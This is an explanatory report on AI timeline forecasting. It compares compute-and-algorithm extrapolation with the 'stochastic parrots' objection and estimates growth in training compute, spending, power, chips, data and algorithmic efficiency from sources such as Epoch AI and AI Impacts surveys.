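# How to weigh compute and algorithmic trends against scepticism about advanced AI

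## The two arguments and the terms they use

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Governments, companies and researchers use these estimates to decide how much to invest, what to regulate and how soon. Forecasters disagree widely, largely because of two arguments. Supporters of the extrapolation argument project forward past growth in computing power, data and methods, and conclude that far more capable systems will probably arrive within years. Supporters of the pattern-matching objection argue from how the systems work. They believe current AI only reproduces statistical patterns, and that no amount of growth will turn it into advanced AI. The term "advanced AI" loosely refers to systems that equal or surpass people across most intellectual work.

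### How developers build and run a language model

Both arguments mainly concern language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. A language model takes in text and predicts how it continues, using a neural network, which is a very large set of adjustable numbers (the weights) arranged in layers. The input goes through a long series of multiplications and additions, layer by layer, to produce a prediction. Training sets the weights automatically.

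The first stage is pre-training. Developers gather an enormous body of text, often with images and sound, remove duplicates and junk, and have the network repeatedly guess the next fragment of a passage. An algorithm compares each guess with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The network learns whatever regularities help it guess, including rules of grammar and facts of chemistry that nobody programmed in.

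In post-training, developers adapt the base model to particular tasks. They may train it further on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and the algorithm makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. People can rate the answers. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can rate them instead, in which case the model's reward depends on being correct rather than on resembling human text.

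Inference is the use of a finished model. Reasoning systems write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer, so they use more computation on each question. Developers also build agents, which are models that have a memory and tools such as a web browser, and can act over many steps. According to Bengio and colleagues, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation at inference, and less from model size alone. Scaling therefore means more than enlarging the network, and a sceptic who predicts that it will fail has to say which kind of scaling they mean.

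A few terms recur throughout the debate:

- Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running an AI system. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single arithmetic step on a computer, such as one multiplication. Developers spend training compute when they build a model and inference compute every time somebody uses it.
- Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. It improves through better methods and better data.
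- Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. Suppose a developer uses four times as much compute as in the base year, with methods that need only a third as much for the same result. Effective compute has then grown twelvefold.
- A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, and forecasters usually judge that by benchmarks.

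Benchmark scores make it easy to compare systems over the years, but they can overstate a system's ability. Some models were trained on the test questions, and Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between results in controlled tests and performance in real conditions.

### The extrapolation argument

Set out step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. The inputs to AI (compute, data and algorithmic efficiency) have grown exponentially.
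2. Capability has risen as the inputs have grown.
3. The inputs can go on growing for some years at something like the same rate.
4. Capability will keep rising with the inputs over that period.
5. So much more capable systems are likely within that period.

The fourth step does not follow from the second, because a relationship that held over one range of inputs can fail over the next. People who make the argument often leave the fourth step unstated, as if it did follow.

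*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives rough yearly rates for the first premise. Compute per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, and spending on hardware by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the past decade. Together these have increased the compute used in the largest training runs about fourfold a year. Algorithmic efficiency has added a further factor of about three a year. Multiplying 1.5, 2.5 and 3 gives 11.25, which the report rounds down to a tenfold yearly rise in effective compute.

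Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion, but this figure is very sensitive to the rate. If the true yearly factor were five, the increase would be about ten million times, a thousandth as much. Genewein and colleagues are tentative about the third premise. They think the pace might hold until at least the end of the decade, but consider it equally possible that the current approach will run into its natural limits by then.

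Some sources report growth as a yearly factor and others as a doubling time, the number of days a quantity takes to double. The conversion is short. If a quantity doubles every *d* days, it doubles 365/*d* times in a year, so

yearly factor = 2^(365/*d*).

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that the time horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, so it grew by a factor of about 3.3 a year (2^(12/7)). Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. Over three years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the starting value by about 35, while a four-month doubling time multiplies it by 512.

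### The pattern-matching objection

The sceptical argument also has a step that its supporters tend to leave out, the third one here.

1. Current AI systems learn statistical regularities in their training data.
2. Learning statistical regularities cannot yield real understanding or reasoning.
3. Advanced AI requires real understanding or reasoning.
4. So more of the same inputs will not produce advanced AI.

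Many readers know the objection from the phrase "stochastic parrots", which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues coined in 2021. The objection's first premise is a fair description of pre-training, and somebody who expects advanced AI soon can accept it. The third premise connects the objection to a forecast. A machine might lack understanding in some philosophical sense and still do everything a forecaster asked about, so the second premise could be true without affecting the forecast.

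### Where the two arguments collide

Sceptics of this kind can accept that companies will buy more chips every year, that methods will improve, and even that capability has risen with the inputs so far. They reject the fourth premise of the extrapolation argument, that capability will keep rising with the inputs far enough to reach advanced AI, because they think this kind of learning has a ceiling. Extrapolators accept the premise because capability has risen with the inputs until now. They also point to scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and compute.

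Genewein and colleagues point out that if each further step in capability requires a multiple of the effective compute that the last one did, exponential growth in effective compute produces only linear progress. If capability instead grows in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially too. They leave open which of these will hold. A forecaster could therefore reject the idea of a ceiling on capability and still expect slow progress.

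Genewein and colleagues argue that even with no further advance at the frontier, better hardware and more efficient methods would cut the cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that needs a billion dollars of compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years. This consequence of input growth does not depend on the disputed premise. Even if sceptics are right about the ceiling on AI capability, a great deal of intellectual work below it could still be automated.

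People often confuse this objection with others that attack different premises. Someone who thinks that money, electricity or data will run short disputes the third premise and need not have a view on understanding. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam disputes the basis for the second premise. He argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that systems handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends suggest, and that the gap is growing. He nonetheless calls the real capabilities impressive.

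Researchers disagree about whether current methods are enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 of them in early October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52.4% thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods suffice and 26.2% thought they might. The percentages are weak evidence because the sample is small and the report is second-hand. But 66% of the same people said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, so at least 19 of them must also have said that it needs a breakthrough. A fair number of researchers seem to think that a breakthrough is necessary but that needing one won't delay AGI by much.

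### Why a forecast needs a stated target

This report has so far used "advanced AI" loosely, but a forecast can't be checked unless its terms are defined. "AGI" is hardly more precise, since every group that uses the term defines it differently. The Cybernews survey defined it as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside its original training, at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech reports that 22.3% of respondents thought AGI, by that definition, already existed.

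Forecasters can use more exact targets. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses the Automated Coder, which concerns only software engineering. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI that covers every kind of office work. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about two still broader targets, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact wording of both.

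| Target | Work it covers | Standard | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Software engineering | A company building AGI would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work | No explicit limit |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Every mainly non-physical occupation | A commercially available system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks | At most five times equivalent human labour |
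| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Every task | Unaided machines do it better than human workers | Below human workers |
| Full automation of labour (Grace and colleagues) | Every occupation | Unaided machines could do it better than human workers | Below human workers |

The researchers who answered the surveys gave very different dates for HLMI and full automation of labour, although the two look almost identical. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too, or come close. The table below shows the year in which the combined forecast for each reached a 50% chance. The first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues, and the 2024 round comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on results that AI Impacts published in September 2026.

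| Survey round | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

In the 2023 round, 1,714 researchers answered the HLMI question and 774 answered the question on labour. Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Asking about occupations instead of tasks shifted the forecast date by 69 years, within one survey of one profession in a single month.

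Slow adoption by employers cannot explain the gap, because respondents were told under both definitions to consider what is feasible and ignore adoption. Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but part of it may be how they asked the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Respondents to the labour question first had to estimate when four particular jobs would be automated, then think of an occupation that would be among the last to go. The 69-year gap is therefore between answers to two questions that differ in setup as well as definition.

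The format of the question changes forecasts a good deal, even when the definition is fixed. Respondents asked to name the year in which HLMI reaches a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for a fixed year put it 34 years away.

The 2024 figures also deserve some caution. Portfolio reports a 10% response rate and notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented. The answers date from December 2024, so they predate most of the models people now argue about.

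Sources can define the same term differently. An earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used "high-level machine intelligence" for machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, a much lower bar than every task. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted, attaches that older definition to the dates that AI Impacts collected for the stricter one. The review's distinction between three events is more helpful: the first existence of a capability, its deployment in widely used products, and a measurable change in the economy or society. A computer scientist who gives an early date for the first and an economist who gives a late date for the third may not disagree.

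The forecasters may also really disagree. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The different targets explain some of the 23-year gap, since AI research is one occupation among many. But the AI Futures update also predicts an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, which is hard to reconcile with AI taking another 23 years to outperform skilled professionals at desk work.

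Forecasters also need to link a target to something they can measure. The AI Futures Project originally used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute that an Automated Coder would require. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to that target, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies.

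### The order of the work

Weighing the two arguments against each other takes several steps, most of which rely on earlier results. A forecaster first estimates the growth of physical compute and data, then the growth of algorithmic efficiency, because effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The forecaster then has to convert effective compute into capability, on benchmarks and in useful work, and decide how long the trend can last before money, power or data run short. The next step is to restate the pattern-matching objection as claims about what systems will fail to do, which experiments can check. The forecaster then reviews both camps' past forecasts to judge how far to trust each, and finally combines the results into a probability that a stated target is reached by a stated date.

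## Measuring the growth of compute and data

A forecaster who extrapolates compute first has to choose what to count. The size of the largest training run shows how much compute a developer can put into one model. Chip sales and the resulting stock of AI chips limit the total compute available to all developers. A company's spending on compute covers experiments and serving customers as well as training runs. These quantities grow at different rates, so a growth rate means little unless the forecaster says which quantity it describes.

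### Fitting a line to exponential growth

The procedure is the same for any series. The forecaster plots the quantity on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps up the axis multiply the value by equal amounts, so steady exponential growth forms a straight line. A least-squares fit then gives

log₁₀ *C*(*t*) = *a* + *b* × *t*

where *C* is the quantity, *t* is time in years and *b* is the slope. The quantity grows by a factor of 10^*b* a year.

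Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, is a useful example because its finances became public as it prepared to sell shares. *The finances of AI*, by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. By the third quarter of 2026 it was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter. Big Technology's *Anthropic's IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* puts its 2025 compute spending at $7.3 billion, based on leaked figures.

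| Period | Midpoint | Spending per year | log₁₀ (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2023.5 | $0.433 billion | −0.36 |
| 2025 | 2025.5 | $7.3 billion | 0.86 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 2026.6 | $40 billion | 1.60 |

The best-fit line through these points has a slope of 0.63, so spending grew about 4.2-fold a year. Epoch's own estimates are fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

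A forecaster should report an interval with the slope. For these three points, the 90% interval runs from 3.6 to 5.1. It reflects only how far the points scatter around the line, and doesn't account for errors in the figures or the possibility that growth will slow next year. The forecaster can at least check for errors by swapping in another source. In its breakdown of company spending, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, a total of $6.8 billion. Using that total instead of $7.3 billion leaves the growth rate at 4.2.

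### How fast training runs have grown

The best-known data series tracks the compute used in the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Developers rarely publish these totals, so outsiders work them out from whatever the company has disclosed. If they know the size of the model and of its training data, they can use a standard approximation:

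training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A token is a short fragment of text, often a word or part of one. If researchers know what hardware a training run used, they can estimate its compute by multiplying the number of chips by the peak speed of each chip, the fraction of that speed the run achieved, and the length of the run.

Over the longer period since 2010, Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4-fold a year and attributes most of it to higher spending. The growth rate also depends on which models the analyst includes. Epoch AI's fit for frontier models leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, game-playing systems that used most of their training compute to simulate games. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Leaving them out is defensible, but awkward now that language models also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning.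 The number of models matters less, as the slope hardly changed when Epoch AI varied the fit between the top five, ten and fifteen models.

The growth in compute has several causes, which will not all last equally long. Compute equals hardware spending times performance per dollar times the length of the training run, so the yearly growth factors multiply too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months, or grew 2.5-fold a year, while their hardware cost rose 1.9-fold a year. Performance per dollar therefore improved about 1.3-fold a year. Epoch AI finds that training runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

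1.9 × 1.3 × 1.4 ≈ 3.5

This is well short of fivefold growth a year. Part of the difference may come from developers using their chips more efficiently, but Epoch could estimate that for only 22 models and found a gain of 1.1-fold a year. The samples also differ, since the supercomputer dataset covers only 10–20% of existing capacity. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, found that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. They charged each run only for the share of the hardware's life that it used up. If hardware improves 1.5-fold a year per dollar, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, costs rising at that rate would buy 3.6 times as much compute each year, which is also less than five. Fivefold growth may be right for the recent past, but the known causes do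 not fully account for it.

The length of training runs will probably stop growing first. A developer who starts later with better chips and methods will overtake one who trains for too long. Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months and expects frontier models to reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. Without longer runs, fivefold growth would fall to about 3.6-fold (5 ÷ 1.4), unless developers added chips faster.

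### Why training runs no longer tell the whole story

The training compute of the largest runs has become a less reliable measure of progress since 2025. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, so a forecaster who ranked the two models by compute would have put them in the wrong order. OpenAI seems to have gained more from extra post-training on a smaller model than from another very large pre-training run.

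The series is also out of date. Grok 4 dates from July 2025, and there appear to be no reliable public estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026. If the largest run had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, ten times Grok 4's total, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

Even an accurate figure for the final training run would leave out much of the compute that developers use. Epoch AI reported in a March 2026 newsletter, listed in its *Our latest work*, that final training runs make up only a minority of spending on research compute, with the rest going to experiments and other development work. Inference also takes a large share of total compute spending, about 40% at Anthropic in 2025 on the figures above.

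Chip sales cover all of these uses, and companies have to report much of the underlying revenue. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, reached customers.

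| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5× | Epoch AI |
| Cost of the most compute-intensive training runs | Since 2016 | 2.4× | Cottier and colleagues |
| Total stock of AI chips, by computing power | Since 2022 | 3.3× | Epoch AI |
| Chips sold per quarter, by computing power | Since 2024 | 2.5× | Epoch AI |
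| Compute spending, Anthropic | To late 2026 | 4× | Epoch AI |
| Compute spending, OpenAI | To late 2026 | 3× | Epoch AI |

The figure for the total stock includes the surge of 2023. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will settle at that rate too. The estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI gives a range of about 15% either side of its estimate for Nvidia's main chip in a typical quarter of 2024, but warns readers not to take its intervals for the Chinese manufacturer Huawei too literally.

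Frontier developers' compute can grow faster than the world's chip stock for a while if they take a larger share of that stock. Epoch AI's list of one researcher's work, *Josh You*, includes an estimate that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of global AI compute in 2025. If their share was 25%, and their compute quadruples every year while the world's stock grows 2.5-fold, they would be using all of it in about three years. The companies' current growth rates are therefore poor guides to the 2030s, even if nothing goes wrong before then.

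### Capacity to run models

FLOP are also a poor unit for inference. To generate each token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights and a record of the text so far from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Epoch AI therefore built an index that also accounts for memory and the connections between chips. A November 2026 summary in its *Publications* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this measure, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. The index is new and the comparison covers a single year, so it would be rash to extrapolate 4.6-fold growth very far. But forecasts of the number of working agents based on FLOP alone are likely to be too low.

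Epoch AI has also estimated that the chips shipped through 2027 would have enough memory to run 33 to 171 million agents at once using frontier models, or billions using efficient open models. The frontier estimate varies fivefold depending on the size of the model and the length of its tasks.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Epoch AI expects a shortage soon, particularly for agents that work through long documents or long tasks. Chips that a company uses to serve customers are unavailable for training, so a shortage could slow the growth of training runs even if total compute grows as expected.

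### Two projections for 2028

Starting from Grok 4 in mid-2025, three years of growth give:

- at 5× a year, 5 × 10²⁶ × 5³ ≈ 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP
- at 2.5× a year, 5 × 10²⁶ × 2.5³ ≈ 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The faster projection is eight times the slower one. It continues the trend in training runs, while the slower projection assumes that the largest run only keeps pace with new chips. Limits on money, power, chips and data each affect which projection is achievable.

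### Money

The hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, pay for most of the expansion. Estimates of their capital spending in 2026 vary with the date and the companies included. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported nearly $700 billion in April, and Epoch AI's trend line pointed to $770 billion. After first-quarter results, the Financial Times counted about $725 billion in planned spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, 77% more than in 2025. Axios notes that some of the money goes on leases and power contracts for future capacity rather than on chips for immediate use.

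If those four companies raised their spending by 77% every year, the total would grow as follows:

| Year | Spending at 77% growth |
|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion |
| 2027 | $1.3 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion |
| 2029 | $4.0 trillion |
| 2033 | $39 trillion |
| 2035 | $124 trillion |

World output is about $120 trillion a year. Spending in 2029 would be a little over 3% of that, which is enormous for four companies but not obviously impossible. By 2033, they would be spending more than the whole world now invests, which is roughly a quarter of output. By 2035, they would be spending more than today's world output. Even very fast economic growth would delay this by only a few years, so the current rate of increase has to end by the early 2030s, and probably well before.

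Finance could become a constraint sooner. In June 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track in the third quarter to exceed the cash from their operations. After that, they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep expanding. In August, however, Epoch concluded from a study of Anthropic that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

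Anthropic's later accounts give some support to both views. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, the company has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, and has $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Of this commitment, only about $70 billion falls due within the next 12 months. If Anthropic's compute spending kept quadrupling, it would reach about $100 billion over the same period, so existing contracts cover roughly two-thirds of that amount. The company can buy more at short notice, as it did in the third quarter.

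Revenue has to pay for this eventually. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* notes that Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47%. Growth of 47% a quarter still compounds to 4.7-fold a year, slightly faster than Anthropic's compute spending is growing. Epoch AI thinks such rates will fall as AI companies approach the size of the world's largest firms, perhaps from threefold a year to twofold, then to growth of 50% or less.

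The growth of compute depends on how fast spending rises, so rapid growth can end even if spending never falls. If companies held their spending at the 2026 level, they would still buy huge numbers of chips each year, but the capacity they added each year would grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, about 1.3- to 1.5-fold a year.

### Power

AI data centres worldwide had a total power capacity of about 30 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025, comparable to peak demand in New York State, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's summary of Josh You's work. If the world's computing capacity grows 2.5-fold each year and chips become 1.3 to 1.4 times as efficient each year, power capacity has to nearly double annually. It would then reach roughly 170 to 210 GW by the end of 2028, about 40% of the average electricity use of the United States.

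A single training run needs far less, though it is harder to supply because the chips have to work closely together. Data centres have grown quickly to meet this need. Epoch AI reports that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for the largest site's power capacity. The difference implies that computing power per watt at these sites grows about 1.4-fold a year.

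A rough calculation shows what the two projections would require. According to Epoch AI, the site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a power capacity of 1.1 GW and a capital cost of $35 billion. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so a training run that used the whole site for nine months at 40% of peak speed would perform about 6.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

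A run at the slower projection of 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need little more than this one site. A run at the faster projection would need more than nine times as much computing power. If site capacity doubles every seven months, a site that large would appear in just under two years, and with more efficient chips it would draw about 5 GW. A developer could also spread the run across several sites. So fivefold growth until 2028 looks physically possible, but only if one developer dedicates a record-sized site to a single run for most of a year.

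### Chips

According to a headline in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in AI chip supply in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit. Making the processors themselves was not the bottleneck. Epoch AI reports that memory now makes up 63% of the cost of a chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024.

The chip industry had spare capacity at the start of the AI boom. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* points out that manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT appeared, mostly for video games. AI companies could take over some of that production. This shift may help explain the sixfold growth of 2023, but it cannot be repeated. Further growth requires new factories and equipment, which take years to build.

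Long lead times make near-term growth in compute easier to predict. Anthropic usually books its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times. When demand exceeded its bookings, it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices. A forecaster can therefore estimate compute through 2027 largely from orders and construction, and must extrapolate only after that.

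*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch, 2024) examines limits from power, chips, data and communication delays between chips. It concludes that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will probably be feasible by the end of the decade, with power and chips as the tightest limits. To reach that total by then, training compute would have to grow about threefold a year from Grok 4. Fivefold growth would pass it in the first half of 2029. The study predates the spending of 2025 and 2026, so its limits may be too low. Still, the threefold rate is fairly close to the 3.6-fold annual growth that would remain once training runs stop getting longer. A central estimate of 3- to 3.5-fold growth a year through 2030 is easier to defend than the fivefold trend.

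### Human text

Training data has to grow along with compute. Under a widely used rule from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), a developer who wants the best model for a given amount of compute should train on about 20 tokens per weight. Combining that with the earlier approximation gives

tokens ≈ √(20 × compute ÷ 6)

so fivefold growth in compute calls for about 2.2 times as much text each year.

| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens needed |
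|---|---|---|
| Size of Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 41 trillion |
| 2028, at 2.5× a year | 8 × 10²⁷ | 160 trillion |
| 2028, at 5× a year | 6 × 10²⁸ | 460 trillion |

Villalobos and colleagues, in *Will we run out of data?* (2024), estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Their figure allows for differences in quality and for training on the same text several times. They expected developers to use up this stock sometime between 2026 and 2032. Only the faster projection would exceed their central estimate by 2028.

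The calculation assumes that all the compute goes into pre-training at Hoffmann's ratio, but developers depart from this in ways that can speed up or slow down the use of the stock of text. Many train smaller models on far more text than the ratio suggests, because smaller models are cheaper to run, and this uses up the stock sooner. Better data selection lets models learn more from each token, which counts as algorithmic efficiency. Reinforcement learning also takes a growing share of compute and needs much less new human text.

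Developers can have models write their own training data, known as synthetic data. But Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on unfiltered text from earlier models lose the rarer parts of the original data and eventually degrade. Filtering reduces this problem and is easiest where a program can check the answers.

A reinforcement-learning environment is a set of automatically scored tasks, such as programming problems with tests that the finished code must pass. The model can attempt each task thousands of times, so training on a modest number of tasks can use a lot of compute. Genewein and colleagues think that data from simulations and real interactions may overcome the shortage of text "relatively smoothly".

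This is plausible for mathematics and programming, where automatic scoring works well. It is less certain for work such as management or legal advice, where results may take months to show and experts disagree about which results are good. A shortage of data could therefore delay AGI across every mainly non-physical occupation while hardly delaying an Automated Coder.

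## Estimating algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure than physical compute. Researchers infer it from the training compute, capability and release date of many models, but AI companies often keep training compute secret, and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed the published estimates of efficiency gains in pre-training, which ranged from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their error bars.

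### Drawing lines through models of equal capability

The more intuitive method starts from a fixed level of capability, such as a benchmark score. The researcher lists the models that reached this level with less training compute than any model before them, plots that compute against release date on a logarithmic scale, and draws a line. The slope gives the yearly gain in efficiency. With only two models, the calculation is

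yearly factor = (*C*₁ ÷ *C*₂)^(1/*t*)

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the training compute of the earlier and later model, and *t* is the number of years between them. If one model took 10²⁵ FLOP and another matched it 18 months later with 2 × 10²⁴, efficiency grew by a factor of 5^(1/1.5), or about 2.9 a year.

This method requires no assumptions about how compute turns into capability. But only a handful of models define each line, and different levels of capability can give very different slopes. In image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the compute needed to classify 60% of the test images correctly halved every 7.7 months, a gain of 2.9-fold a year. For 88% accuracy it halved every 0.67 months, a gain of about 250,000-fold a year. Methods cannot have improved that fast. The same problem arises with language models. Anson Ho mentions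 slopes of 30,000-fold and even 244 million-fold a year, but he treats these as outliers and pays more attention to the median.

A related check is to compare OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which took about as much compute to train. The newer model scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ho uses the way scores rise with compute to convert this difference into an efficiency gain of two- to fivefold a year.

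### Fitting an equation to compute, capability and time

The alternative is to write down how compute, capability and time should relate, then fit the equation to all the models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did this in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), starting from a scaling law:

*L* = *E* + *A* ÷ (*N* × *q*_N)^α + *B* ÷ (*D* × *q*_D)^β

Here *L* is the model's prediction error, *N* its number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in its training data. *E* is the error that no model can remove, and *A*, *B*, α and β are constants. The two *q* terms describe how efficiently a model uses its weights and data. If *q*_D doubles, half as much data gives the same prediction error. The key assumption is that both *q* terms grow exponentially with the calendar date.

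They fitted the equation to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved every eight months, a gain of about 2.8-fold a year. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) puts the 95% interval at 1.5 to 64.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced prediction error with a capability score. They gave each of 179 models a single score from its results on 38 benchmarks, the same approach that underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, and assumed that

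capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

where *k* is the return on extra compute and *b* is the quality of a model's methods and data. Compute and methods have improved together, so it is hard to tell which of them raised capability. The researchers therefore measured *k* within families of models that share a training recipe and differ in compute. Only three families had enough data, all of them Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

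Their equation also gives a rough breakdown of past progress. Fivefold annual growth in training compute contributes 0.168 × ln 5 ≈ 0.27 units of capability a year, and better methods and data contribute about 0.30. The total is close to the 0.55 units a year they observed at the frontier.

The sixfold estimate depends heavily on the choice of model family. The original LLaMA models give fivefold, Llama 2 gives fourfold and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, and the intervals together run from 1 to 50. The researchers could not explain why Llama 3.1 differs so much, and they trust that result less. Without it, the overall estimate would be four- to fivefold.

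### The estimates compared

Some researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency from prices instead of training compute. In *Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tracked the price of reaching a given level of performance with open models, whose weights anyone can download. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they estimated that efficiency improved about threefold a year.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. The paper fits trend lines to models from 2023 to 2025. A weighted average of the slopes gives a 60-fold improvement a year, although the weights are subjective, and the median gives 16-fold.

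| Source | Method | Data | Gain per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Fitted equation | Language models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | About 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Fitted equation | Benchmark scores; three Llama families for the return on compute | About 6× | 1× to 50× across families |
| Gundlach and colleagues, price study | Price of fixed performance, less hardware gains | Open models | About 3× | – |
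| MIRI | Lines at fixed capability | Models from 2023 to 2025 | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× (80%), around an overall judgement of 20× |
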